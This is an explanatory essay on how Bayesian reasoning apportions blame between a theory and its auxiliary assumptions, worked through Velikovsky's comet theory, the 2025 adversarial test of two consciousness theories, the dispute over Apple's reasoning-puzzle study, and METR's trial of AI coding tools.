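Strevens wanted his formula mainly for judging ad hoc rescues, in which people save a theory from a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary. Gershman (2019) applies the Bayesian treatment of auxiliaries to people's resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists commonly treat as a flaw in reasoning. He points out that ad hoc hypotheses can also lead to discoveries.

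Strevens calls a rescue glorious if the auxiliary is to blame and desperate if the theory is. In the best cases, T is much more probable than A and is itself close to certain, as Newton's theory was when Adams and Le Verrier proposed Neptune. In the worst cases, T is improbable from the start and A is not.

His example of a desperate rescue, taken from Howson and Urbach, comes from *Worlds in Collision* by the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky. Velikovsky held that giant comets had passed close to the Earth and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Such upheavals should have left records all over the world, but there are only scattered stories of miracles. Velikovsky explained the missing records by saying that the events were so terrible that humanity had repressed the memory of them.

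Let T be the theory about comets and A the assumption that people would have remembered. Suppose a sceptical reader gives T a prior of 0.01 and A a prior of 0.95, and treats them as independent. The lack of records is expected unless both are true, so the partial posterior is also the full posterior. The probability of T falls to about 1 in 2,000, while the probability of A barely changes.

A reader who began with T at 0.99 would lower it only to 0.83, and would raise the probability of collective amnesia from 0.05 to 0.84. Strevens accepts that Velikovsky may have reasoned consistently from such beliefs. Strevens's account can therefore explain why most people found the rescue absurd, but it cannot show that Velikovsky should have agreed with them. Mayo's objection about Oliver Lodge and the ether applies here too.

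Strevens gives an example between these extremes, in which neither changing the theory nor changing the auxiliary is plainly desperate. Galaxies move in ways that the known laws of gravity cannot explain unless most of their mass is invisible. Most physicists have changed the auxiliary and accepted dark matter, while a minority, following Mordehai Milgrom, would change the law of gravity for very small accelerations.

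A proposal by Salmon, which Mayo describes, suits such disputes better than a formula about one theory and its negation. Salmon would compare two packages, each made up of a theory and auxiliaries that allow it to imply the evidence. The probability of the evidence if each theory is false then cancels out. But if both packages imply the motions of the galaxies, those motions cannot favour either one, and the comparison depends only on how probable each package was beforehand. To make progress, physicists need evidence that the two packages do not both predict.

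Even an improbable rescue can be worth investigating. *The Duhem Problem* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who kept working on his theories although he knew they had done badly in tests, because he hoped they would eventually succeed. A low posterior is a reason to withhold belief, but scientists also choose projects for what they might learn.

Strevens's account also has to explain why a successful rescue can make the replacement auxiliary believable. When A loses most of its probability, its alternatives gain what it loses. Most of them usually predict the result no better than A does, so the few that do predict it gain nearly all of that probability.

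Suppose that T starts at 0.95 and A at 0.8, and that the two are independent. One alternative to A has a prior of 0.01 and, together with T, makes the result certain. All the other alternatives, and all of T's rivals, give the result a probability of 1 in 100. After the result, this replacement for A rises from 0.01 to 0.81, and T rises slightly to 0.96. If the replacement had instead given the result the same 1 in 100 probability as the other alternatives, it would have risen only to 0.04, and T would have fallen to 0.79.

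The partial posterior of T is 0.79 in both versions because the formula uses only the priors of T and A. The formula therefore leaves out the contribution of a replacement that predicts what actually happened, which keeps the probability of T at 0.96.

People often design such a replacement after seeing the result, which makes it easy to overstate its prior. If its prior was really 1 in 10,000 and the other figures stay the same, the replacement reaches only 0.04 and T falls to 0.80. But a replacement with a very low prior can still become probable if the result is just as hard to explain in any other way. If the other alternatives and T's rivals also gave the result only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the replacement would again reach 0.80. Before Adams and Le Verrier did their calculations, a planet in the particular orbit they proposed would have seemed very improbable, but the other possible arrangements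 of the solar system accounted for Uranus's motion less well.

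## A 2025 test of two theories of consciousness

People who rescue a theory usually choose which auxiliary to blame after seeing the result. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, tried to limit that choice through an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on an experiment, on what each theory predicted, and on what would count as failure. Both theories failed part of the test, and their supporters still blamed auxiliaries.

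### Two theories and one experiment

According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously in separate circuits. Information becomes conscious when a network of distant areas, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it. Supporters call this amplification ignition. Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features of experience, such as its unity. According to IIT, consciousness is the power of a network as a whole to affect its own state. A quantity called phi measures how far that power exceeds what the network's parts have separately. IIT's supporters think the network with the most phi is mainly at the back of the brain.

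*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) separates each theory's core from its proposed implementation in the brain. The cores, global broadcasting and phi, are difficult to test directly, so the experiment concentrated on the theories' testable claims about the front and back of the brain. If T is a theory's core, its brain implementation and every assumption about the measurements are auxiliaries.

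The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants watched for a few target images, which let the researchers separate seeing an image from needing it for the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

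| Prediction | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where activity reveals what a person sees | Prefrontal cortex: true of an image's category, but hardly of its orientation | Back of the brain: true of both |
| 2. How long the activity lasts | Bursts when an image appears and disappears: only the first occurred | As long as the image: true of category, but not of orientation |
| 3. Which areas synchronise | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly: not found with the agreed measure | Early visual and category-selective areas, throughout: not found |

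The failure of the second prediction was the biggest problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded in the predicted way to both the appearance and the disappearance of an image. The consortium had good reason to reject an insensitive method as the explanation, because the same analysis found this pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere, and many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when images appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) likewise concludes that insensitivity cannot explain the missing response.

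But a supporter can blame a different auxiliary. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, reports that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of workspace theory, questioned whether people had experienced each image for as long as it was on the screen. This excuse has some basis, because *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which the two sides wrote beforehand, says that the theory predicts a second burst if the person consciously notices the image disappear. The consortium used a surprise memory test to check that people had seen the images, but remembering a face does not show that someone noticed when it vanished. The excuse is still strained, since the images appeared one at a time in the centre of the screen.

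### What each side could blame for the third result

IIT predicted that when someone looks at a face, the brain area specialised for faces stays synchronised with the early visual areas, V1 and V2, until the face disappears. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the face area and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears. The agreed estimator, pairwise phase consistency, measures whether the rhythms in two places keep the same timing relative to each other from trial to trial. The results supported neither prediction. The face area and the early visual areas did synchronise, but only briefly and at low frequencies, and mostly because both were responding to the image appearing.

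Supporters of workspace theory could blame the estimator. The consortium acknowledges that noise easily disturbs measurements of rhythm, so it tried a second estimator, which tracks whether two signals strengthen and weaken together. With this one, the researchers did find links between the prefrontal cortex and the category-selective areas at the predicted time in the patients with electrodes. But they chose it after the first had failed, so it is open to the same suspicion as the vitamins in Mayo's example.

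IIT's supporters had a better case for blaming electrode coverage. Doctors place electrodes where patients need them, and only 12 were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who defend IIT, argued that this was too few to test the prediction. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed its rule for including electrodes and so let in some that showed no sustained activity.

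The consortium's statistics suggest that the electrode evidence against synchrony was weak. Ferrante and colleagues calculated that these data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as probable without the predicted synchrony as with it. Someone who had given the synchrony a probability of 0.7 would lower it to 0.67 using the first figure and to 0.32 using the second. The magnetic recordings also counted against synchrony, by a factor of more than 3, but IIT's supporters complained that those recordings mixed active brain tissue with tissue that the images had made less active.

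The same supporters suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than the analysis emphasised. The 2025 paper describes IIT as predicting synchrony in the gamma band, which consists of fast rhythms, but Chis-Ciure found that the final pass-or-fail criteria had not specified gamma. It is therefore unclear whether synchrony at a lower frequency would have counted as a success. Leaving the frequency open would make synchrony weaker evidence for IIT, just as allowing halves and quarters made a match weaker evidence for Prout's rule. This is because a theory with an adjustable quantity has to spread its probability over all the values it allows, as Costa (2025) explains in *Evidence and Elimination*.

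Finally, IIT's supporters could accept the result, give up the claim about synchrony at the back of the brain, and keep phi. Workspace theorists could keep global broadcasting and revise the role of the prefrontal cortex. Nobody had agreed on how probable the predicted synchrony was if either theory's core was true, or if it was false, so nobody could calculate how much probability each core should lose.

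### What can gain must be able to lose

Chis-Ciure worries that supporters will credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on an auxiliary, and calls this a "one-way evidential ratchet". The main example is Dehaene's commentary. Dehaene said the experiment could not test IIT's mathematics, but treated the prefrontal burst at the start of each image as confirming the workspace account itself. He attributed the unfavourable results to electrode coverage and the coarseness of the signals.

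Probability theory rules out this combination. Suppose that a pass has a probability of 0.6 if T is true and 0.3 if its rival is true. The test must either pass or not, so the probability of a failure is 0.4 if T is true and 0.7 if the rival is. In general,

P(fail if T is true) = 1 − P(pass if T is true),

and the same holds for the rival. If T makes a pass more probable than the rival does, it must make a failure less probable by exactly the same amount. In the example, a pass doubles the odds of T against the rival, and a failure multiplies them by 4/7.

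Chis-Ciure calls this the No-Free-Confirmation Lemma. It also covers tests with more than two possible outcomes. The outcomes' probabilities add up to one whether T or its rival is true, so the differences between each outcome's probability under T and under the rival add up to zero. So if some outcome would support T, at least one other would count against it.

Supporters therefore cannot claim both that a failure would leave the core's probability unchanged and that a pass would have raised it. If T and its rival make a failure equally probable, they also make a pass equally probable, so neither outcome favours one over the other.

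### How little the core may lose

A Bayesian can object that a theory's core may rightly gain a lot from a passed test and lose very little from a failed one. Chis-Ciure considers this the strongest objection. Dorling's calculation for the Moon showed that a theory can survive a failed prediction almost unharmed when its rivals also gave little reason to expect the result. The core can also lose little because several doubtful steps separate it from the data.

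Suppose a theory's core has a probability of 0.5. Its brain implementation has a probability of 0.5 if the core is true and 0.2 if the core is false. The measurement has a 0.6 chance of being good enough, whether or not the implementation is right. The theory passes the test only if the implementation is right and the measurement is good enough.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
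|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Brain implementation | 0.35 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Adequate measurement | 0.60 | 1 | 0.49 |

A failure halves the probability of the implementation but lowers the core's by only 0.06, while a pass would have raised the core's by 0.21. This difference does not bias the test towards the core, because the test had only a 21 per cent chance of passing. The larger but less likely gain balances the smaller but more likely loss.

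Chis-Ciure accepts all of this, replying that the losses can be as unequal as the probabilities require, provided that a failure lowers the core's probability by some amount. This is correct, but it lets supporters meet the requirement with a very small loss. If the measurement had only a 0.1 chance of being good enough, a failure would lower the core's probability from 0.5 to 0.49, while a pass would raise it to 0.71.

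With such a poor measurement, though, the test has less than a 4 per cent chance of passing. Anyone who says after a failure that the measurement was hopeless should have been willing to say beforehand that the test would almost certainly fail. If they expected it to pass, they were relying on the measurement they now reject.

### Recording the blame in advance

Chis-Ciure proposes a rule for public claims, called the Reach Principle, under which a success supports a theory only as deeply as the matching failure would have counted against it. The lemma does not prove this rule, because the lemma applies only where people have fixed the probabilities in advance, which they have not done for theories of consciousness. The argument for the rule is that what an experiment tests cannot depend on its result.

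To apply the rule, researchers would add to their preregistration, the plan they publish before analysing the data, a list of the possible outcomes and what each would count against. They would also state which assumptions both sides accept, how good the data must be, and what supporters have agreed to change. For a repeat of IIT's third prediction, part of the list might look like this:

| Outcome | What it would count against |
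|---|---|
| Sustained synchrony at the frequencies named | Nothing in IIT |
| Sustained synchrony only at other frequencies | The claim about frequency |
| No sustained synchrony, with enough electrodes | The claim that these areas synchronise |
| Too few usable electrodes | Nothing |

With this list, a successful prediction would support the claim about synchrony but would not test phi. Supporters who wanted it to count as evidence for phi too would have to add phi to the third row.

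Cogitate preregistered the predictions and the criteria for passing, but not which part of a theory a pass would support or a failure would damage. Chis-Ciure concludes that the third result counts against IIT's proposed brain implementation if the data were good enough, and otherwise against nothing. Preregistering which part each result would test would not by itself have settled whether the data were good enough, but agreeing beforehand on a minimum number of electrodes in V1 and V2 might have.

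A prediction can matter a great deal to a theory and still be a poor test of its core. Chis-Ciure cites an analysis by Negro that judged all of Cogitate's predictions peripheral, because they depend on so many auxiliary assumptions. Negro and colleagues later mapped the links between IIT's claims and found that the third prediction was the most important one about the brain, which can be true even if the earlier judgment was right.

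Supporters could still revise their theory after a failure. Existing support would carry over only to the parts that had not changed, and the rest would need a new test. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) complains that expensive collaborations may fail to eliminate theories because scientists normally revise them in light of new evidence. This approach partly answers that complaint, since the record would at least show which version had failed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

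### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

The Reach Principle concerns which part of a theory gains or loses support, but not how much. Ferrante and colleagues called for a formal way to weigh results by how central each prediction was and how reliable the measurement was. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) had already proposed one in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*. Each side would state how probable it considers each possible result. The researchers would then use Bayes's rule to score the theories on a common scale and add up the evidence from successive experiments, so no single experiment would have to be decisive. Corcoran and colleagues also accept that a theorist who attributes a surprising result to special circumstances, and hardly changes their mind, may be reasoning correctly.

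A second collaboration, INTREPID, has adopted part of this scheme. It compares IIT with active inference and neurorepresentationalism, two theories based on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. For each experiment, the theories' leaders recorded their predictions and rated their confidence in them as low, medium or high.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a moving pattern makes a stationary face at the edge of vision seem to disappear. Participants then either look towards the face or keep their eyes still while the display moves to give them the same view. Active inference predicts, with high confidence, that the face will reappear sooner for people who move their eyes. IIT and neurorepresentationalism allow either that result or no difference, IIT with low confidence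 and neurorepresentationalism with medium confidence. Robinson and colleagues explain that a theory may need extra auxiliary assumptions to make any prediction about an experiment designed to test another theory, and that this lowers confidence in the prediction.

Suppose that active inference gives a faster reappearance a probability of 0.9 and no difference 0.05, while IIT gives each of them 0.45. A faster reappearance would then double the odds of active inference against IIT, and no difference would divide them by 9. The odds of active inference could fall much further than those of IIT because its prediction is more confident. IIT's leaders also cannot decide afterwards how much they had relied on their auxiliary assumptions.

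The researchers have to convert the labels "low", "medium" and "high" into probabilities, and the result depends on how they do it. In December 2025 they were still collecting data, and Robinson and colleagues said only that they might carry out the combined Bayesian analysis. The *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), for another INTREPID experiment, commits more firmly to using it.

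## Puzzles that reasoning models failed in 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI systems failed on larger versions of some classic puzzles. Within days, critics replied that the test was at fault. Unlike the two sides in the consciousness experiment, the researchers and their critics had not agreed beforehand on what would count as failure.

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. T is the claim that these models can carry out general step-by-step reasoning. A combines three assumptions: the puzzles had solutions, a full answer fitted within the output limit, and the format allowed a fair test of the models' ability. If T and A are both true, a model that solves small versions of a puzzle should also solve larger ones. The result, E, was that accuracy on the larger versions fell to almost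 zero.

### Where accuracy collapsed

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Each model attempted four puzzles, 25 times at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and produce. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

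| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Size at which models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 255 moves for 8 disks | About 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 24 moves for 4 of each colour | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
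| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 in the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit.

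The researchers then put a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, expecting that following a method would be much easier than finding one. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, so they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as choosing them. That inference is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method generates every move. But the method for Checker Jumping is only to try each possible move and back out of dead ends, so the model still has to do a long search.

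### What the critics got right and wrong

If the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs. The first version of Apple's paper included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, citing an earlier proof. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from their revised paper, saying that a larger boat would change the puzzle too much. They added that most of the collapse had already happened at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

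Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. An early draft assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list of moves after every move, so it would run out of tokens at about seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers objected that the models did not work this way. The corrected version allows 10 tokens per move, so an 8-disk answer needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4 per cent of the limit. Answers fit within the limit up to 12 disks.

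Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before this limit, but keeps the original conclusion by suggesting that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He chose this new auxiliary to blame after the first one failed. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the paper, and Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, used this to dismiss the paper, calling it "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the paper's point about River Crossing is correct regardless of who made it or why.

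There is better evidence that models cut short their work on the longest answers. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, and it makes A doubtful for nine disks or more, but it does not explain the failures at eight.

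In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. They concluded that the poor results Apple reported on this puzzle came from the impossible cases. That conclusion is too strong, because the models Apple tested had already failed with three pairs, and Apple had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 100-pair version is also easier than it sounds, since everyone can get over by repeating one step in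 which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also wrongly describe larger groups with that boat as having many solutions, after explaining earlier that there are none.

### Dividing the blame puzzle by puzzle

The main rival to T is the view that reasoning models mostly reproduce patterns from their training text. Someone who held this view would have expected them to fail on long or unfamiliar puzzles. The rivals' share, r, is therefore close to 1, as in Dorling's example of Marx, and his formula reduces to the one for the lamp:

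new odds of T = old odds of T × P(not A).

Suppose the prior probability of T is 0.7. The probabilities of A in the next table are rough judgements based on the evidence above, except for the zeros, which follow from arithmetic and the proof about the boat.

| Failed puzzle | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 6 or more pairs, boat for three | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
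| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 12 disks | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Each row starts again from 0.7. One cannot simply multiply the effects, because a format that hid the models' ability on one puzzle may well have hidden it on another.

No reasoner could have passed the tests in the first two rows. Failure had a likelihood of 1 whether T was true or false, so it does not change the probability of T. Adding more impossible cases would lower a model's average score but still provide no evidence about T. A model could have correctly answered that these cases had no solution. Lawsen claims that models received zero for doing this, but gives no example.

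The 8-disk puzzle has a solution, and the answer takes up only a small part of the permitted output, so the test itself is unlikely to explain the failure. The probability of the theory, T, therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.19, while the auxiliary assumptions, A, remain fairly probable. Someone less sure of the format, who gave A a prior probability of only 0.7, would still lower the probability of T to 0.41.

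The 3-pair crossing is harder to judge because the wording mattered. Chan found that models did much better when the prompt called the puzzle by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of describing actors and agents. The unfamiliar wording may have hidden their ability, which would make A false. But a general reasoner should be able to apply the same rules under different names, while a model that had memorised a solution would need the familiar ones. Chan also saw models give correct answers that their working had not reached, which again suggests memory. He rejects Apple's main conclusion but regards this as the best argument for it.

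The other two puzzles received less attention. Lawsen objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, although the simulator accepted either. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a solution. Nobody in the exchange found a comparable fault in Checker Jumping, where the models failed on a puzzle that takes 24 moves.

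### Knowing a method and carrying it out

These calculations assume that a model would succeed if T and A were both true. But a model with the right method might still make a mistake. If it got each move right 99.7 per cent of the time, it would solve the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi in 91 per cent of attempts, the 8-disk version in 46 per cent and the 10-disk version in 5 per cent. Its scores would seem to collapse even though its method and its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

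*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a more detailed account of this kind as an alternative to a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of earlier text, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. They tested a formula with two quantities that vary with the model and the prompt on three models and eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It matched most of the results well, across about 200,000 prompts.

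They also found that a constant error rate fits poorly, and Apple's results support this. Claude almost always solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. If errors were that rare and equally likely at every move, the first error in a failed 8-disk attempt would come on average near move 120, but it came around move 40 or 50. Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles with this randomness on, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues switched the randomness off.

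Slips hardly matter if T is only the claim that a model can find a correct method, but they are direct evidence against T if it includes the claim that the model can carry out the method for hundreds of moves. Much of the dispute comes from this ambiguity. Chan concedes that the models may be unable to execute hundreds or thousands of steps by hand, but denies that this shows they cannot reason. He doubts that he could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

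Lawsen's last test bears on the first meaning. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. But this program is a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that it probably appears in the training data. A model that had only memorized it would also pass, so this result raises the probability of T very little.

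*LEAD* (2026) describes a later experiment designed to show whether a model failed because it chose the wrong move or because it lost track of the pieces. Researchers gave the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then had it write down each move and the resulting position.

### When a test hides an ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do under good conditions, from performance, what they do on a test. A student can perform well by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers testing language models often remember that a model can succeed without competence but forget that a competent model can fail. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability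 being tested.

Three things can make a test go wrong. The test can demand an extra skill. Some models, for example, seem worse at grammar when researchers ask them to pick the better of two sentences than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives each sentence. A test can also allow too little computation, so that the same model fails a question with short working and answers it correctly with longer working. Or one process inside the model can interfere with another. In one experiment, a small network had developed a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still worsened its test results.

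Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is separate from the ability in question. Writing out 255 moves may well make performance worse, but whether it is separate again depends on whether T includes carrying out a method. They recommend looking inside a model to find out what caused a failure, which would test the auxiliary separately.

Researchers can also change the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort they use to get a system to show what it can do. The effect can be very large. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of two leading models on circuit problems that required increasingly long chains of steps. On the longest, one model got 1 answer out of 100 right and the other got none. A model given a tool for running code got 44 out of 50 right.

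Someone who used the 1 per cent score to predict what the model could do with ordinary software would have been badly wrong. But the 88 per cent score does not show that the model had the ability without tools, because the computer carried out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason. They compared their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand.

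A better setup can also do part of the task for the model without running code. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, into small pieces and completed it without a mistake. This is strong evidence that language models can take part in very long chains of reasoning, but weaker evidence that one model could have kept the chain in order by itself, since people designed the system that did so. Anyone making a claim about ability therefore needs to specify whether it concerns a model alone or a model with particular tools and support.

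### What later models can show

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, each arranged in levels of difficulty. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On River Crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable as the levels rose. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level, where GPT-5 Pro and Claude both collapsed. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on Checker Jumping. The newer models solved some harder levels but still failed at others, and each was strong on different puzzles.

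This study has some of the same weaknesses as Apple's. Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when a model does not produce a complete, readable answer within its token limit, and they did not raise the limit for harder puzzles. They argue that a sudden drop points to pattern matching because a genuine reasoner would get worse gradually, but their own formula for accumulating errors gives a sharp drop even when every move is equally reliable. Companies have since released more capable models, so the difficulty levels at which these six failed are not a guide to the best systems at the end of 2026.

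Even a perfect score from a new model would not show that the 2025 models had the ability to solve these puzzles, because the new model's training was different and may have included the puzzles and the many discussions of them that followed Apple's paper. Its success would count against the broader claim that language models in general face a fundamental barrier to solving them.

A new model's success can even make the older models look worse. If the new model passes exactly the same test, the puzzle was solvable in that format, which makes A more probable. Suppose this raises the prior of A for the 8-disk puzzle from 0.9 to 0.97. The original failure would then lower the probability of T, as a claim about the 2025 models, from 0.7 to 0.07 instead of 0.19. But the format could still have suited the new model better than the old ones. To find out what the old models could do, researchers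 have to test them again under better conditions, as Chan did with Claude.

### How many excuses a claim can have

After any failure, someone can say that a better prompt, more computation or another tool would have brought out the ability. The circuit problems show that this is sometimes true. But someone who says it after every failure and counts every success as proof of ability is using Chis-Ciure's one-way ratchet, which makes the claim of ability untestable.

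The remedy is to state how likely a given setup is to reveal the ability if the model has it. Suppose each serious attempt at elicitation has a 0.5 chance of revealing the ability if T is true, and no chance if T is false. Each failed attempt then halves the odds of T. If the probability of T starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.54 after one failure and 0.23 after three. This holds only if the attempts are independent. Ten rewordings of the same prompt may share one fault and so provide little more evidence than a single attempt, just as ten weighings of chlorine by the same biased method provide little more than one.

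A defender of T can reply that each attempt had only a 1 in 100 chance of working. Three failures would then leave the probability of T at 0.69, almost unchanged. But that defender should have predicted the failures, and should not expect the model to show the ability in ordinary use unless users have a much better way of drawing it out.

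## A trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down

Apple's puzzles tested models working alone, but most programmers use AI as an assistant and want to know whether it saves them time. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial that tested this. The programmers were slower with AI than without it, although both they and outside experts had expected, on average, a large time saving.

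### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

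Some earlier studies had measured output in lines of code or number of changes, which can rise with AI even if nobody gets more done. Because the developers in METR's trial defined their tasks before the coin flip, the researchers could compare how long similar work took.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
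| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured on 246 tasks | 19% more |

After using the tools for weeks, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. This belief is poor evidence that AI saved them time, because they had expected nearly the same saving before they started.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent. On the usual assumptions about random error, a result like this is more than 40 times as probable if AI made no difference as it would be if AI saved programmers 10 per cent of their time. An unlucky draw of tasks is therefore a poor explanation for the failed prediction.

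### Faults in the tools and faults in the trial

T is the claim that the AI tools of early 2025 saved experienced open-source developers time. A is the assumption that the trial tested T fairly. A covers the developers' practice with the tools, the choice of projects and tasks, the date of the tools, the sample and the time records. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The table sorts the main ones by whether each would make T or A false.

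| Explanation | Fault in | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's code was unreliable | T | Developers accepted under 44% of its suggestions | Supported |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | T | Developers often reported this | Supported |
| Developers knew the work too well to need help | T | AI slowed them more on familiar tasks | Supported |
| Developers overrated AI and used it too much | T | They believed it was saving time | Supported |
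| The projects were unusually large and old | A | Developers said AI did worse in complex code | Supported |
| Developers needed more practice | A | No clear gain over the first 50 hours | Open |
| More computation or better prompting would have helped | A | Not tested | Open |
| Keen users of AI stayed away | A | Nobody gave this reason during recruitment | Open |
| The tasks were untypical | A | Normal work, but smaller than usual | Open |
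| Developers did more than the task required when they had AI | A | Those who said so slowed down less | Open |
| The models were out of date | A | Most were leading models at the time | Weakened |
| Developers dropped tasks selectively | A | Those who dropped none by accident still took 21% longer | Weakened |
| Developers misreported their time | A | Screen recordings showed a similar slowdown | Weakened |

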